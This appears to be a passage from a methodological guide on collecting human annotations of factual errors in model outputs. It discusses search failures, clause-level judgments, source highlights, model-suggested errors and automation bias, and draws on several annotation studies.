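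**A second group to verify marks.** Michael Bernstein and colleagues introduced Find-Fix-Verify in 2010 for Soylent, a word-processor add-on that sent editing work to Mechanical Turk. Some workers found passages that needed editing, others rewrote them, and a third group voted on the rewrites, so nobody approved their own edits. For factual errors, a project could skip the rewriting and have the second group check each mark against the source. Or it could keep the rewriting as a test of the marks, since a false mark leaves the worker with nothing to correct.

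Suppose the first group checks 1,000 statements, 5% of which are wrong, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Each verifier accepts 90% of the real errors and 20% of the false marks.

| Stage | Real errors marked | Correct statements marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group only | 40 | 95 | 30% | 80% |
| One verifier accepts the mark | 36 | 19 | 65% | 72% |
| Two verifiers both accept it | 32 | 4 | 90% | 65% |

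Verification is efficient because the second group checks 135 marks rather than 1,000 statements. But it can only remove marks, so it never recovers the ten errors that the first group missed, and each further vote removes a few correct marks. A project that uses verification could therefore encourage the first group to mark anything doubtful and leave the second to remove the false marks. Giving verifiers some unmarked statements as well would show how many errors the first group had missed, and might discourage verifiers from approving everything.

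The calculation assumes that verifiers make their mistakes independently. If the guidelines don't specify whether 10 km from an attraction counts as "close", or if the source is so long that nobody finds the relevant sentence, the verifiers are likely to repeat the first group's mistake. Two votes would then remove far fewer false marks than estimated in the table.

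## Helping annotators find information in long sources

An annotator can show that a source supports a statement by finding one sentence, but has to search the whole source to show that it doesn't. Search shortcuts therefore lead to false "not checkable" labels.

### Why absence is harder to establish

As a rough model, suppose an annotator reads a random share *s* of a source and labels a statement "not checkable" if nothing relevant turns up. If any one of *k* scattered passages would support the statement, the chance of missing them all is:

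(1 − *s*)ᵏ

An annotator who reads half the source has a 50% chance of missing a fact that appears once, but only a 12.5% chance of missing one that appears three times. If confirming a statement takes two separate passages, the chance of finding both is 25%. Annotators are most likely to miss small details, because a source often mentions them only once.

A clean check can expose a search shortcut if the only support for its statement is one sentence deep in a long source. An annotator who doesn't search far enough is likely to miss that sentence and wrongly label the statement "not checkable". A planted error that adds an unsupported fact can't expose the shortcut, because even someone who labels everything "not checkable" without opening the source will label that fact correctly.

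When errors are rare, failed searches can outnumber them. If a source supports 950 of 1,000 statements and doesn't mention the other 50, an annotator who misses the support for 10% of the 950 will wrongly label 95 statements "not checkable", in addition to the 50 that should get that label.

Annotators who search honestly also take longer when the fact is absent. Someone who reads from the beginning needs to read about half the source, on average, to find a fact that appears once, but has to read all of it to confirm that a fact is missing.

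### Where keyword searches fail

Many annotators search for a keyword instead of reading the whole source, and the hotel study's instructions encouraged this. In an invented example, an annotator checks four statements about the Harbour Museum against a visitor guide of several thousand words.

| Statement in the output | Keyword | Text of the guide | Label after the search | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
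| The museum has step-free access. | "step-free" | "A ramp leads from the quay to the main door, and lifts serve every floor." | Not checkable | Supported |
| It opened in 1987. | "1987" | "The council bought the customs house in 1984. The museum opened three years later." | Not checkable | Supported |
| The harbour walk is about two miles long. | "mile" | "The harbour walk covers 3.2 kilometres." | Not checkable | Supported |
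| Dogs are allowed in the galleries. | "dogs" | "Dogs are welcome in the courtyard." Several pages later: "Only assistance dogs may enter the galleries." | Supported | Contradictory |

The searches for "step-free", "1987" and "mile" find nothing, which leads to over-marking. The search for "dogs" leads to under-marking because the annotator stops at the first match. Better search habits would have prevented some of these mistakes. Searching for "harbour walk" instead of "mile" would have found the distance, and reading every match for "dogs" would have revealed the contradiction.

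Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, recorded how people reword searches that fail. Two trained annotators searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for evidence on 1,448 medical claims from Twitter, starting with the medical terms in each claim. The researchers examined 50 claims for which only a reworded search had succeeded, and counted 56 changes. In 32 of these, the annotator replaced a term with another name for the same thing, such as "Rona" with "corona", "IBS" with "irritable bowel syndrome", or a drug's brand name with its active ingredient. Annotators can't make this kind of change if they don't know the other name. Another 11 changes made a term more general, for example by shortening "Vit C 500mg" to "Vitamin C".

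### How often annotators miss evidence

Wührl and colleagues' annotators had three minutes to refine their initial search. They labelled 447 claims (31%) unverifiable because they still had no evidence. Refining the search turned up evidence for another 244 claims, so annotators who stopped after the initial search would have labelled 48% of the claims unverifiable.

The annotators also rated how likely a longer search was to succeed. They were confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of the 447 claims and that none existed for about a quarter, and they couldn't tell for the rest. These ratings are guesses, and a database of articles is much harder to search than a single document. But they show that when search time is limited, the same label can cover both claims that have no evidence and claims whose evidence the annotator didn't have time to find. A separate label for unfinished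 searches would distinguish the two.

Wührl and colleagues suggest lifting the time limit for claims that a model predicts are checkable. Their own model would help little, because 74% of the claims it predicted to be checkable actually were, compared with 69% of all claims.

Knowing the subject may also help annotators find evidence. Nine computational linguistics students and ten people with a biomedical background checked the same ten claims. The two groups' majority labels matched on eight. On the other two, the biomedical group found support and the students found none. Ten claims are too few to establish a pattern, but missing support is the mistake one would expect from people who don't know what else to search for.

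Annotators seem to miss less when they are well chosen and the source is smaller. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VERITRAIL*, collected labels for 560 claims from answers that a language model had written using 1,479 news articles. Six Upwork freelancers took a 42-claim screening test, and the four who passed labelled the claims. For each claim, they saw only the nine or ten articles on the relevant story, roughly 6,000 words in all. One of the researchers separately labelled every claim, with access to the full collection.

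The researchers kept the majority label for 81% of claims and used their colleague's label for the other 19%. They used the colleague's label when a claim needed articles that the freelancers had not seen, when no label had a majority, or when the freelancers had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence. Since 13% of claims needed further articles, missed evidence probably led the researchers to replace no more than about 6% of the labels. Shortening the source thus seems to have caused more wrong labels than poor searching did. A project that shortens its sources to spare annotators work should check that the removed text doesn't support any of the statements.

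The freelancers could also tick a box to say they were unsure, with no penalty. Agreement was much higher on the 56% of claims where nobody ticked it (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68) than on the rest (0.38). The box is therefore an easy way to find labels that need a second search.

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in two older datasets. *FEVER* (2018) contains 185,445 short claims that people checked against the introductions of Wikipedia pages. To measure what the annotators had missed, experts repeated 1% of the work with no suggested time limit and looked for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Against the experts' set, the regular annotators' evidence had a precision of 95% but a recall of 72%.

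The missing evidence affected the labels less than that recall suggests, because one good sentence is often enough to settle a claim. The dataset's creators checked 227 examples and judged 91% to be correct. They later recovered some of the missing evidence through a competition in which research teams built automatic fact-checkers, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018). When a team's system retrieved evidence that was not in the dataset, people reviewed it and extended the evidence in the test set.

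For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) gave annotators a real search query and a Wikipedia page. Annotators had to mark the passage that answered the query or report that there was none, which took 80 seconds on average. Experts could measure precision, but not recall, by reading the marked passages. The researchers therefore had 25 people annotate each of 302 examples, to see how often some found an answer where others reported none. They put the upper limit of human recall for passages at 85%, so a single annotator presumably finds less than that. Some of the shortfall reflects reasonable disagreement about whether a passage answers the query.

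### Judging one clause at a time

One remedy is to divide the output into small pieces and require a decision on each. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, tested this on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, which averaged about 5,200 and 3,100 words. Three people rated each summary as a whole. Three freelancers also judged every clause as supported or not, and the researchers calculated a score:

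score = supported clauses ÷ all clauses

When different people scored the same summary out of 100, the standard deviation averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause judgments. For the stories, the averages were 18.5 and 6.8. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. If an annotator judges 30 clauses and gets each one wrong 10% of the time at random, the score varies by only about 5.5 points. Two annotators can therefore give a summary similar scores while disagreeing about which clauses are wrong, but a dataset of error spans requires agreement on the clauses. The story ratings also came from an earlier study with different annotators, so the comparison isn't only between methods.

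The method's main advantage for span annotation is that annotators must make a decision about every clause, including those they leave unmarked. It doesn't make searching the source easier. Annotators should also see each clause in its place in the output, because a fragment such as "and opened three years later" means little alone.

Clause judgments take longer, so Krishna and colleagues asked whether annotators could judge only some of the clauses. They drew a different random sample of the finished annotations for each annotator. Scores based on half the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is an identical ranking), but the standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, scores for the biomedical summaries varied more than whole-summary ratings did.

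Halving the number of clauses doesn't halve the annotation time, because the annotator still has to get to know the source. In a separate experiment on the stories, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall. If a 30-clause summary takes 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses and 40 for each of the rest, judging 15 clauses instead of all 30 saves about 38% of the time.

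Partial annotation is also a poor fit for outputs with few errors. If a summary has one wrong clause, an annotator who judges half of the summary has a 50% chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this limit but considered it unimportant for the error-prone systems they studied. The limit matters more for better models and for anyone who wants the error spans themselves. A dataset built this way should record which clauses nobody judged, so that users don't assume they are correct.

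### Highlighting passages in the source

Another approach is to show annotators where to look. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a model to highlight the part of a news article that bore on a summary sentence. Mechanical Turk workers then checked 100 such sentences, half of them wrong, with three workers on each. The average time per sentence fell by 21%, from 225 seconds without highlights to 178 with them. Agreement rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

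The workers may have agreed more often only because they followed the same highlights. Kryściński and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the two groups, and warned that highlights could bias workers even when the instructions call them suggestions. The model also highlighted the words in the summary that it predicted were wrong, which comes close to suggesting a verdict.

In another test, workers who hadn't seen the model's highlights marked the relevant parts of the article themselves. In 65% of cases, the model's highlight fell entirely within the text the worker had marked.

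Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy on much longer sources. They altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries of stories by changing a name or adding a negation. Annotators judged these and 50 unaltered clauses in one of three conditions.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
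| Chosen by a model | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Highlights helped at first, but the advantage disappeared as people learned the story. The experiment also left out wholly invented facts, which are the hardest kind of error. A highlight can usually point to a passage that contradicts an altered name or an added negation, but nothing in the source corresponds to an invented fact.

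The model that chose the highlights included the right sentence among its top three suggestions only 61% of the time, so 39% of supported clauses would have seemed unsupported to annotators who looked only at those suggestions. Accuracy stayed high because annotators didn't rely on the highlights. Nearly all of the five freelancers who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source. All five used Ctrl+F, though one did so only for the biomedical articles, and they searched hardest before deciding that a clause was wrong. This searching also explains why the highlights saved so little time overall.

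Most highlighting aids show only supporting evidence, so an unsupported sentence gets no highlight. In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) designed highlights that could also show a passage that contradicted the sentence, one that nearly matched it, or the place where a reader would expect to find the information. When experts sorted a sample of unsupported sentences, 11% had a contradicting passage, 36% had a near match, 36% had only an expected place and 17% had no relevant passage. In the last two groups, which make up more than half of the errors, a highlight could at best show where the fact was missing.

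Four research students tested these highlights on 76 summary sentences from 30 interview and meeting transcripts. For each transcript, one student checked the sentences with highlights and another checked them without. With highlights, the average time per sentence fell 30%, from 108 to 76 seconds, and accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. With so few sentences, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

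The highlights in that test were also better than a new project could expect. Trained crowd workers made them. For incorrect sentences, the software showed these workers an explanation of the error, so someone had to find the errors before the highlights were made.

Ernst and colleagues then tried highlights chosen by Gemini 2.0 Flash, with two annotators and 14 transcripts. These saved almost as much time (86 seconds against 118), but accuracy fell from 77% to 68%, so a time saving alone isn't evidence that the work is equally good. The annotators said the highlights were less focused and often ran over several paragraphs. This test was even smaller, so it doesn't establish that automatic highlights reduce accuracy, and newer models may choose better passages.

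Highlights didn't improve accuracy or overall speed in *LONGEVAL*, even when Krishna and colleagues chose them by hand. Ernst and colleagues suggest that the highlights were poor, but the number of statements per source may be a better explanation. Krishna and colleagues' annotators judged many clauses about the same story, whereas Ernst and colleagues' students checked two or three sentences per transcript, and Kryściński and colleagues' workers checked single sentences. In all three studies, highlights saved time on the first few statements about an unfamiliar source. A project could therefore get much of the same benefit without highlights by giving one annotator all the outputs from the same source.

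### Replacing the source with a summary

A summary of the source saves more reading than highlights do, but it removes the text that an annotator would need to check that something is absent from the source. In *Collecting Cost-Effective, High-Quality Truthfulness Assessments with LLM Summarized Evidence*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested summaries on a related task, asking 200 Prolific workers to rate the truth of claims from US politics on a six-level scale. Half of the workers could open web pages about each claim, and the other half saw summaries of those pages written by Llama 3 8B, a small language model that was given the claim.

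The workers with summaries completed about 15% more judgments in the same time and agreed with each other more. Each group chose the same level as professional fact-checkers 31% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The average error was about 1.3 levels in each group, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.17 to 0.11.

This is good evidence that the summaries did little harm in that task, but the workers weren't using the full pages thoroughly. In about 85% of cases in both groups, they looked no further than the first link. Replacing a page with a summary makes little difference to an annotator who would have read only a small part of it. Roitero and colleagues warn that summaries may omit important details, but they did not test what happens when a summary leaves out the fact that decides the answer.

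That risk is greater in faithfulness annotation, because a fact missing from a summary may still be in the source. If a summary kept the support for 80% of statements, an annotator who trusted it would label the other 20% "not checkable", twice the failure rate in the earlier calculation. A mistake in the summary could also make a false statement look supported, especially if the same model wrote both the summary and the output. A safer design would use the summary as an index, with each point linked to its source passage, and require annotators to search the full source before choosing "not checkable".

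### Many edits to one checked summary

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMEDITS*, kept the full source but made much more use of each reading. Their method has three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document and a summary of it, and rejects the summary if it has any error or awkward wording.
2. A language model makes about 30 small changes to the accepted summary, some of which alter its meaning.
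3. The same annotator labels each edited version as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline.

In one example, the accepted summary describes a way to improve image generators "when training data is limited". Replacing "novel" with "new" leaves the summary correct, but replacing "limited" with "abundant" introduces an error. The annotator has already found the support for the original wording, so they only have to judge the change.

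Two professional annotators and three of the researchers produced 6,348 labelled summaries of documents from ten areas, including legal bills, podcasts and Shakespeare's plays. The work took about 150 hours and cost about $3,000, or 85 seconds and $0.47 per summary. Kasner and colleagues paid crowd workers a similar amount for each output. Laban and colleagues estimate that conventional annotation would have cost twenty times as much, assuming 30 minutes per summary. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for all three labels and 0.92 after they removed the borderline cases, about 6% of the total.

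The low-cost dataset contains errors deliberately inserted with a model, so its labels can test automatic detectors but can't show how often a summarisation system makes mistakes. Of the inconsistent summaries, 78% contain a changed name or phrase and only 22% contain an added fact, so the dataset has relatively few of the statements that are hardest to check. Most of the documents are also shorter than 2,000 words.

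A mistake in the first step spreads to many labels. If an annotator accepts a summary with an unnoticed error and the model makes 30 edits, about 11 of them would be labeled "consistent" at the dataset's overall rate. Each of those labels would be wrong unless the edit happened to remove the error. Since each accepted summary supports so many labels, paying two people to check it adds little to the cost per label.

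### Splitting the text

Some tools reduce the amount of text on the screen. *FALTE* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reveals the output one paragraph at a time. When an annotator points at a name, the tool highlights its other occurrences, so the annotator doesn't have to search for it with Ctrl+F. It does not highlight other phrases that refer to the same person, such as "the custodian".

Twelve crowd workers used the tool to mark incoherent passages in 160 summaries, which averaged 36 sentences each. Goyal and colleagues report that the workers rarely marked correct text but often missed errors, whereas workers in the hotel study over-marked. This may be because Goyal's workers judged whether each summary made sense in itself, so they couldn't mark a correct fact as an error after failing to find it in a separate source. However, the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

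A long source can also be divided among several annotators. Suppose five people each read a fifth of it, and a statement counts as supported if any of them finds support. Each person can read their part carefully, but there are more chances of a false match. If each reader wrongly reports support for an unsupported statement 3% of the time, at least one will do so 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵). The method therefore reduces over-marking but risks more under-marking.

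It also fails when the evidence is spread over several parts. If one part of the museum guide gives the purchase date and another gives the opening as "three years later", neither reader can confirm that the museum opened in 1987. Readers should therefore collect any passage that might be relevant and leave the verdict to someone who sees all the passages.

Metropolitansky and Larson's automatic error detector works similarly. A language model selects relevant sentences from different parts of the text, and a separate step reaches a verdict from the combined evidence. If the detector finds support for a claim in an intermediate summary, it next checks only the text that the supporting passages summarize, but if it finds none, it checks the text underlying everything it has just read, in case it missed something. A team of human annotators could likewise widen its search whenever someone reports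 that a fact is missing.

### Quotations and search records

Metropolitansky and Larson also required their freelancers to copy at least one quotation from the articles for every claim they labelled supported or refuted. A reviewer can check a quotation in seconds without reading the rest of the source. The rule would also catch the mistake about dogs in the museum guide, because "Dogs are welcome in the courtyard" doesn't support a statement about the galleries.

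Annotators did not have to quote the source when they labeled a claim "insufficient evidence", since there was nothing to quote. This made it the quickest label to submit, although it should take the most searching. The freelancers earned $15 to $20 an hour, so they had little reason to exploit this. Workers paid a fixed fee would have more reason, and a quotation rule by itself could lead them to use the label wrongly more often.

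A project can balance the effort between labels by requiring a short record of the search for each "not checkable" label. The record could list the search terms, including at least one synonym, and quote the passage where the fact would most likely have appeared. For the statement that the museum's café serves lunch, an annotator might quote the guide's paragraph on visitor facilities. Ernst and colleagues found that 17% of unsupported sentences contained invented facts that had no natural place in the source, so the form should let annotators report that no such passage exists. Software can also record searches and scrolling, which takes workers no time and is harder to fake than a written record.

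The record also helps anyone who verifies the "not checkable" labels, because they can see which search terms have already failed and try others.

### When an aid is wrong

Each aid can mislead annotators by pointing to the wrong passage or leaving out the right one. Judging clause by clause avoids both risks because it doesn't direct annotators to a passage.

| Aid | Points to the wrong passage | Leaves out the right passage |
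|---|---|---|
| Highlights in the source | A near match may pass as support | A supported statement may look absent |
| Summary of the source | A mistake in the summary may make an error look correct, or the reverse | The fact looks absent, and rereading the summary won't help |
| Edits to a checked summary | The annotator may misjudge every edit to that fact | A contradiction missed at the start carries over to most of the edits |
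| Divided source | One reader's false match can outweigh the others' correct searches | Evidence spread over two parts may look absent |
| Required quotation | A reviewer can see that the quotation doesn't fit | A worker who finds nothing to quote may choose "not checkable" |

A project can measure how much annotators depend on highlights by including a few test items with misleading ones. Some items should highlight an irrelevant passage when the real support is elsewhere, and others should highlight a near match when another passage contradicts the statement. Comparing annotators' accuracy on these items and on similar items without highlights shows how much misleading highlights reduce accuracy.

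The result determines how good the highlights need to be. Suppose annotators are right 78% of the time without highlights and 82% with correct ones, as in Ernst and colleagues' test, but only 60% of the time with wrong ones. If a share *q* of the highlights is correct, they improve accuracy when:

*q* × 82% + (1 − *q*) × 60% > 78%

That requires more than about 82% of the highlights to be correct. If wrong highlights lowered accuracy only to 75%, having 43% correct would be enough. Telling annotators to keep searching beyond the highlights can lower this threshold, but it also reduces the time saved.

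## Letting a language model propose errors for people to judge

Besides highlighting passages in the source, a language model can compare the source with the output, list every possible error, and give a reason and the relevant passage for each. An annotator then accepts, rejects or edits each suggestion, and so spends less time looking for errors and more time judging arguments about them.

For the museum summary, an invented list of suggestions might look like this:

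| Suggested error | Model's reason | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "every day" | The source gives the opening days as Tuesday to Sunday | Accept |
| "The café serves lunch" | The source mentions no café | Accept, after searching the source |
| "old customs building" | The source says "former", which does not mean "old" | Reject |

Suggestions should reduce missed errors, because they draw attention to statements that a tired or hurried annotator would skip. They should also save search effort when the error is a contradiction, which an annotator can confirm in seconds by reading the passage that the model quotes. When the model reports that a fact is missing from the source, the annotator still has to search, because the model would give the same reason if it had overlooked the supporting sentence. An annotator who trusts that reason instead of searching will wrongly label the statement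 "not checkable" whenever the model has overlooked its support.

Suggestions may also lead annotators to accept a plausible mistake, like the one about "former" and "old", or to stop looking for errors that the model did not list. In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers checked claims with the help of either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those given explanations relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong.

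### Experts auditing a model's verdicts

The most detailed recent test is by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*. They studied long research reports that AI systems write after searching the web. PhD-level specialists, in fields such as public health and control theory, checked sentences from these reports in three steps:

1. Each expert wrote six research questions in a field where they had published. Three AI systems wrote reports on them, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.
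2. The experts labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, without help from the fact-checking agents used later.
3. In three further rounds, they saw the verdicts and reasons of an AI fact-checking agent, usually a stronger one each time. They were to change a label only if the agent had better evidence or reasoning.

Hidden tests, which were claims with known answers, made up 25% of the items. To make most of them, the researchers inserted a realistic error into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The rest were genuine, narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

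In this procedure, called Audit-then-Score, the experts later work mainly on claims where the agent's verdict differs from the current label. After each round, the accepted changes become the new labels.

| Round | Agent | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
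| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three rounds of auditing together took about half as much time as the first pass. A project with less money could audit only some of the disagreements. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing only a random half of the disagreements in each round, accuracy still reached 85.3% by the end.

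They also recorded how the agent affected the experts' answers.

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after seeing the agent's answer | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The rows that end in a right answer add up to about 80.5%, so the table appears to describe round 1 rather than the final result. With 143 hidden claims, the shares correspond to 87 right answers from the experts alone, 104 from the agent alone and 115 from the experts after seeing the agent's answers, so the experts did better by judging each of the agent's verdicts than they would have by accepting them all.

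The experts were misled on only 2.8% of all the hidden claims, but this understates the risk because the agent was usually right. The expert was initially right and the agent wrong on 23 claims, and the expert switched to the wrong answer on four of them (17%, 95% interval about 7% to 37%).

On the 16 claims that both got wrong, no expert reached the right answer. Any method that looks for disagreements has this weakness, because a shared mistake gives nobody a reason to look again. Using a different model in the next round helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

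### Limits of the 90.9% figure

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were planted errors, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, better than the experts did alone or in round 1. Their low initial score therefore mainly shows that they missed many errors.

The experts' final score of 90.9% is a poor measure of over-marking. If accuracy depends only on whether a claim is supported, they judged 130 of 143 claims correctly. They could have reached that score by catching all 120 planted errors but wrongly flagging 13 of the 23 correct claims, a false-alarm rate of 57%, or by clearing every correct claim but missing 13 planted errors. False alarms matter more on the real claims in the test set, because only 27% of those were unsupported.

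The experts also saw some claims up to four times, and no comparison group rechecked its labels without an agent, so part of the improvement may come from rechecking alone. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators revised their own earlier error marks without help from a model. They deleted about 10% of the marks and added 30% to 41% more.

*DeepFact* is also an imperfect guide to ordinary annotation. Its experts judged claims through an open-ended search of the scientific literature, whereas most annotators of factual errors compare an output with one source. Crowd workers may be less willing than specialists to overrule a confidently worded explanation.

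### Finding missed errors in summaries

FINAL, a benchmark of news summaries, is closer to the usual task. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They built it from 1,650 summaries in DeFacto, an older dataset whose annotators had explained the errors they found. The researchers considered the work too hard for crowd workers and did it themselves, with one person on each summary.

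The researchers first turned the old explanations into lists of separate errors. About a quarter of the explanations needed no changes and about half only needed splitting up, but the rest were vague, incomplete or wrong. They then asked GPT-4o to list as many further errors as possible and filtered its suggestions by hand. They told the model in the prompt that the summary was inconsistent with its source, which encourages a model to find errors.

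This increased the number of errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. Anyone using the original labels would have counted a detector's correct findings in those 128 summaries as false alarms.

The researchers removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right. One summary said that an astronaut had "left" the International Space Station, while the article said only that it was time for him to leave. Removing such cases makes the labels more reliable but the benchmark less like real work, where annotators have to decide them.

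Two people separately judged the suggestions for 150 summaries and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. This measures agreement only about the suggestions, not how many errors both DeFacto's annotators and GPT-4o missed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some such errors probably remain.

When reviewers side with a model against the original label, it is also hard to tell whether the model corrected a mistake or just persuaded them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two older summary datasets. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other.

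The reviewers agreed with the models more often when the models reported an error than when they found none. They accepted 43 of the 44 errors that both models had reported in summaries labelled correct, but agreed in only 27 of the 40 cases where both models had found no error in a summary labelled wrong. The models may have been more accurate when they reported errors. However, the reviewers could see the models' reasons and marked spans, so they may also have found a specific error report more convincing than a verdict of no error. Hiding the reasons from half of the reviewers would have helped to separate these explanations.

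### Time and agreement with pre-filled marks

Machine-translation researchers have compared annotation with and without suggestions more directly. In Zouhar and colleagues' study of AI-assisted annotation, translators corrected error marks from GEMBA, an error-finding tool based on GPT-4.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
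| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Agreement on scores (Spearman correlation) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on scores calculated from marks | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The time per error fell by more than half, mainly because there were more than three times as many marks. The time per segment fell by only about 10%. GEMBA alone made 1.51 marks per segment, so the annotators finished with about as many marks as they started with.

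As with highlights in the source, agreement may have risen only because people followed the same suggestions. Agreement on scores is more informative because the annotators gave the scores themselves, but the suggestions could have influenced both annotators in the same direction. The scores given with suggestions also matched a separate set of expert ratings more closely than scores given without them, which is better evidence than agreement.

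Zouhar and colleagues looked for signs of blind acceptance. The translators made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, which suggests that they did not gradually stop checking. They added no marks to 88% of the segments that GEMBA had left unmarked. The researchers took this as a sign that GEMBA missed little, and calculated that skipping unmarked segments could save up to 24% of the budget. But translators who trusted GEMBA too much would also have added few marks, and they did miss some of the planted words in the attention checks described earlier.

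Riley and colleagues also tested automatic suggestions, including GEMBA's, with professional translators who marked errors in more detail. The translators kept about 48% of the suggested marks, changed or deleted the rest, and added roughly two new marks for every suggestion. The suggestions cut annotation time by 12% for Chinese–English translations and 2% for English–German. In nearly every comparison, the suggestions also brought the translators' marks closer to those that people had made and then revised without a model.

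The two studies used similar suggestions but got very different results. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, unaided annotators marked less than a third as many errors as GEMBA, while in Riley and colleagues' study they marked 2.7 times as many as the automatic systems. Suggestions therefore seem to add the most when annotators would otherwise mark few errors. Thorough annotators still have to find most errors themselves.

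If the main goal is to save time, it may be better to show annotators several translations of the same text side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, doing this with three translations cut the time per segment by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, without any suggestions from a model. Disagreement between annotators also fell. As with long sources, annotators save time by reading the source once for several outputs.

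### Testing for blind acceptance

Planted errors that the model leaves unmarked show whether annotators still look for errors themselves. Testing whether they also accept false suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias, requires a separate check in which a suggestion marks correct text as an error.

Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document in each language pair. They randomly chose one or two words that none of three annotators had marked, and labelled them as a major error. The annotators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few annotators kept far more than the others, including one who kept 78.8%.

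When errors are rare, accepting false suggestions can have a large effect on a dataset. Suppose a model checks 1,000 statements, of which 5% are wrong, and flags 90% of the errors and 10% of the correct statements. Reviewers then have 45 real errors and 95 false suggestions to judge. If they accept 95% of the real errors, recall is 86%, but precision depends on how many false suggestions they accept.

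| False suggestions accepted | False marks in the dataset | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 12 | 78% |
| 24.8% | 24 | 64% |
| 78.8% | 75 | 36% |

The last reviewer adds little, since accepting every suggestion would give a precision of 32%.

Random marks are probably easier to reject than a model's real mistakes, which come with a plausible reason. A harder check would use a model's argument that a correct statement is wrong, after an expert has confirmed that the argument fails. Ten such checks per person would be enough to find extreme cases. Someone who accepts 10% of false suggestions would accept five or more of the ten less than 1% of the time, while someone who accepts 78.8% would do so 99% of the time.

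Better models will not necessarily solve this problem. If nearly all suggestions are correct, reviewers have little reason to examine each one, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be the most convincing. The visual-search experiments described earlier suggest that people become less likely to report something when it is rare, so reviewers who rarely see a false suggestion might also become less likely to reject one.

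Crowd workers may be more easily influenced than professional translators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts for subjective tasks, some of them with a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Factual errors are less subjective, so the effect may be smaller, but categories such as "misleading" are still subjective enough for it to occur.

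In the same experiment, the model scored much higher when the researchers tested it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. A dataset made this way can therefore exaggerate the accuracy of the model that helped make it, and perhaps of related models. For this reason, Zouhar and colleagues advise against using pre-filled marks to evaluate automatic error detectors. They also noticed that their method ranked translations by GPT-4, the model behind GEMBA, as the best.

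### When to show the suggestions

One way to limit this influence is to collect people's own marks first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for identifying characteristics of speakers from text, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made an initial judgment. The model caught some examples that people had overlooked. StorySumm's hybrid protocol also combines human and model findings.

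*JuICE* (2026) applies a similar idea to spans. Its annotators looked for cultural and linguistic errors in text written by language models:

1. Two native speakers separately marked each text, with a reason for every mark.
2. A model marked further possible errors.
3. Each person checked the other's marks, and both checked the model's.
4. A mark stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed that it was an error.

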